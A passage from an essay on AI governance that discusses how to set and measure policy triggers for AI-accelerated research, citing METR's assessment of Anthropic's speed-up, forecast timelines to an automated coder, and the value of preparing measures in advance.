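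A trigger is useful only if people can measure whether it has been met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After METR's investigation, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the company seemed to have already crossed that threshold (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

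Choosing what to measure is part of the difficulty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence and estimated that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast. A trigger set at a fivefold speed-up would have gone off if it relied on the staff's answers, but not if it relied on METR's estimate. Even using METR's estimate, it would be unclear whether a twofold trigger had been reached, because METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3.

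It also matters who does the measuring. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration then under way. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's own report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the removals by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That may be true, but outsiders then have to take METR's word for the result. A company that must slow down when a measure passes a threshold also has a reason to prefer measures that stay low. An outside body would solve much of this without revealing the company's methods if it had full access, used a measure fixed in advance and had to publish whether the threshold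 had been crossed.

The trigger must also leave enough time to act, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives estimates that show how short that time could be. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. On those figures, the speed-up would reach 5 times after ten months and 20 times about eleven months later. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, a rate he derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, going from 5 to 20 times would take just under eight months.

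A government that waited for a fivefold speed-up before acting would therefore have less than a year before AI could do all the coding. That may be enough time to enforce an existing law, but it is very unlikely to be enough to negotiate a treaty. Forecasts this uncertain can't pinpoint where to put the trigger, but they can show that some measures take too long for governments to wait for one. Governments have to start those measures now or find a way to make them faster.

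Preparation can often do that. In the earlier example of a port whose protection takes a year to install, acting now costs 12 and waiting costs 14.6. Suppose the port could spend 2 now on designs, permits and a contract, so that if a forecast a year later showed a need for protection, it could start working immediately. Even if the protection still cost 10, the expected total would fall to 5.8. The same reasoning applies to drafting an emergency law, training inspectors or agreeing how to verify a treaty before anyone knows whether they will be needed.
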